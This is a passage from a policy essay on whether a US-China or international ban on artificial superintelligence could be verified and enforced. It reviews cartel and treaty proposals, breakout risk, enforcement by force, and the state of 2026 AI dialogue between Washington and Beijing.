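Instead of a treaty on AI itself, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, or run such systems on special chips and separate networks. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s missiles sat in remote underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments made these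 choices for other reasons, but Vaynman and Volpe think they could now make similar ones to keep military AI identifiable. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. A cartel could help limit AI weapons, but its rules would not stop a company from training ASI as a commercial product.

### How the claim stands in late 2026

Katzke and Futerman concede that an agreement would be harder to verify if training were spread over many sites or if algorithms needed much less hardware. The way companies now build and use AI creates two further difficulties.

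The treaty would target the most advanced general-purpose systems, which are also commercial products. Inspectors would need to tell a permitted model from one that was too close to ASI, and both might come from the same company, data center and staff. This problem differs from telling military AI from civilian AI, and inspectors could not solve it by checking the size of a building. Stopping such projects would also cost a great deal, since customers already depend on the models they produce.

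Coding agents now help to build AI, which also makes a ban harder to verify. When an agent writes code or designs an experiment, the computers run a finished model, just as they do when answering a customer's question, so a project that relied on agents might look from outside like an ordinary commercial service. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to learn what the agents were working on, which is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Keeping training computers apart from military ones, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would not help with this.

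A state can also use computers outside its territory. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. An agreement that counted only the chips inside the United States and China would miss any that either country rented elsewhere.

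Better algorithms are the most serious long-run threat to a verifiable ban. Rendall and colleagues expect them eventually to let people develop ASI on widely accessible hardware. Inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips, so a ban based on hardware would probably have to tighten over time or be replaced.

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treated many of these problems as unsolved, including which computers governments would need to monitor during a halt and how they could check that known computers were complying with it. Katzke and Futerman's claim that ASI would be easy to distinguish therefore holds best for a single enormous training run at a new site, and less well for the ways developers may actually approach ASI.

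### What current proposals ask for

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for an "Off Switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. Under its plan, a worldwide halt would follow and last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue, which might take decades. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build the switch together, because building it does not commit them to using it.

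MIRI has since published the full text of an example treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would prevent the creation of ASI until developers could build it safely. MIRI acknowledges that it would give up some beneficial AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. This last risk is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and MIRI accepts it because it considers a race more dangerous.

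The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes a less restrictive approach. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the project offers it as a recommendation, called Plan A, rather than a prediction. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says that the two countries would track 98.5 percent of AI chips with the help of audited sites. AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s. When models matched human geniuses in the middle of the decade, developers would pause to work on alignment, then deploy millions of such systems. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes it will be about ten years before people can build untrackable computing power.

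As a made-up example, suppose that the world has 20 million advanced chips, that building ASI takes 10 million of them for a year, and that one state secretly holds the entire untracked 1.5 percent, or 300,000 chips. That state has about 3 percent of the chips it needs, but better algorithms reduce the requirement every year.

| Yearly fall in the hardware needed | Time until the hidden chips are enough |
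|---|---|
| 30 percent | About 10 years |
| 50 percent | About 5 years |
| 67 percent | About 3 years |

A plan that needs ten years of safety could work only at the slowest of these rates, unless it also restrained research on algorithms. Plan A has one advantage over a stricter ban, because a small secret project would start far behind the monitored data centers that run powerful AI. If every country had dismantled its data centers, the same 300,000 chips might be the most powerful cluster in the world.

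In *Idea: The Intelligence Explosion Convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that governments agree on a process for deciding what to ban before they agree on a ban. Technical benchmarks would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had passed them, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention, where delegates could use advanced AI to help them deliberate. A one-month pause is much easier to accept than a ten-year limit, and countries would gain less by cheating on it. But if verification takes a year or more to develop, as Plan A assumes, governments would have to start that work long before the convention met.

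### Leaving when the goal is close

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also doubts that Plan A's "trustless" verification would remove the need for trust, because each side would have to rely on the other's declared chip count, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the other side not to use inspections for spying. Plan A would cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and by its own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist.

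A state can also obey an agreement while it prepares for breakout, a rapid push to build the forbidden weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to guard against breakout by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, after a change of president.

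Under a ban on superintelligence, inspectors might need two months to be sure that something is wrong, governments another month to agree on a response, and the response six months to take effect. In that case, no party could safely come within nine months of building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do not say how close a party may come. Plan A would let countries run AI as capable as human geniuses for years, and millions of such systems could make the final step to superintelligence very short.

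Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that in a trust dilemma, neither side wants to leave while the other stays. This meets Friedman's demand for a reason to keep accepting the agreement, as long as the payoffs stay the same. But the payoffs may change as ASI gets closer. A state that could finish building ASI in a few weeks would run less risk of attack than one that needed two years, so racing alone would look more attractive then than when the parties signed. Even a government that wanted to stay might leave if it believed its rival was about to.

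### Who would enforce a ban

Some supporters of a ban think it would need to be backed by force. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Under such an agreement, preemption would be the penalty for breaking the treaty as well as a danger of racing.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement needs this. If each state prefers restraint as long as its rival shows restraint, there will be few violations to punish, and once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough." But this argument relies on governments believing that rivals would attack a secret project, and the historical evidence suggests that a large attack on a nuclear power is unlikely. A government that expected only sabotage might start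 a secret project anyway.

Writing the penalty into a treaty could make it less dangerous in some ways. The parties could agree on what counts as a violation, who judges the evidence, and which warnings must come before any attack. A government would then be less likely to attack by mistake, or to misread an attack as the start of a general war. These rules would help most against a smaller country that had not signed the treaty and had no nuclear weapons. They would help much less if the violator were China or the United States, because bombing either could start a nuclear war even if the treaty allowed it. Each can also veto any United Nations Security Council decision to use force.

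Using force can also damage verification. Iran's declared nuclear sites were open to IAEA inspectors before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency within weeks. States might refuse to tell inspectors where their data centers are if they thought the information could be used to bomb them.

The most believable penalty between the two great powers is probably that the other side would restart its own project. This carries no risk of war, and it is the rational response in a trust dilemma. But a state that keeps enough chips and engineers ready to restart quickly can also use them to break out of the agreement quickly. Strengthening the penalty therefore makes the agreement less stable, and the two governments would have to agree on a compromise between a strong penalty and a stable agreement.

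### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Katzke and Futerman think that a lack of political will, more than technology, is the main obstacle to an agreement. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, though about something much broader than ASI. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm it, according to CBS News. Both governments announced a dialogue in September. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both statements, the governments promised another exchange in or by November and a hotline for AI incidents.

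The White House now says "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). So despite its title, the dialogue is about AI in general, which Katzke and Futerman think states cannot control by treaty. This usage could also complicate any later talks, because a ban on ASI must clearly distinguish ASI from other AI, and American officials now use one term for both.

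In November, before a third summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of this needs inspectors, since each government would choose what to share.

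Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, Global Times reported. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

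The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the summit included this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The commitment would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer approved a strike or a machine chose it. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles.

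The two governments have announced no limit on how capable an AI either may build. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it." But days later Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

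Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests an approach that needs no treaty, which he calls "AI safety in parallel." Each country would keep advancing its AI and reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did, CBS News reported. This avoids the problem of verification, but the race would continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over AI chips still unresolved.
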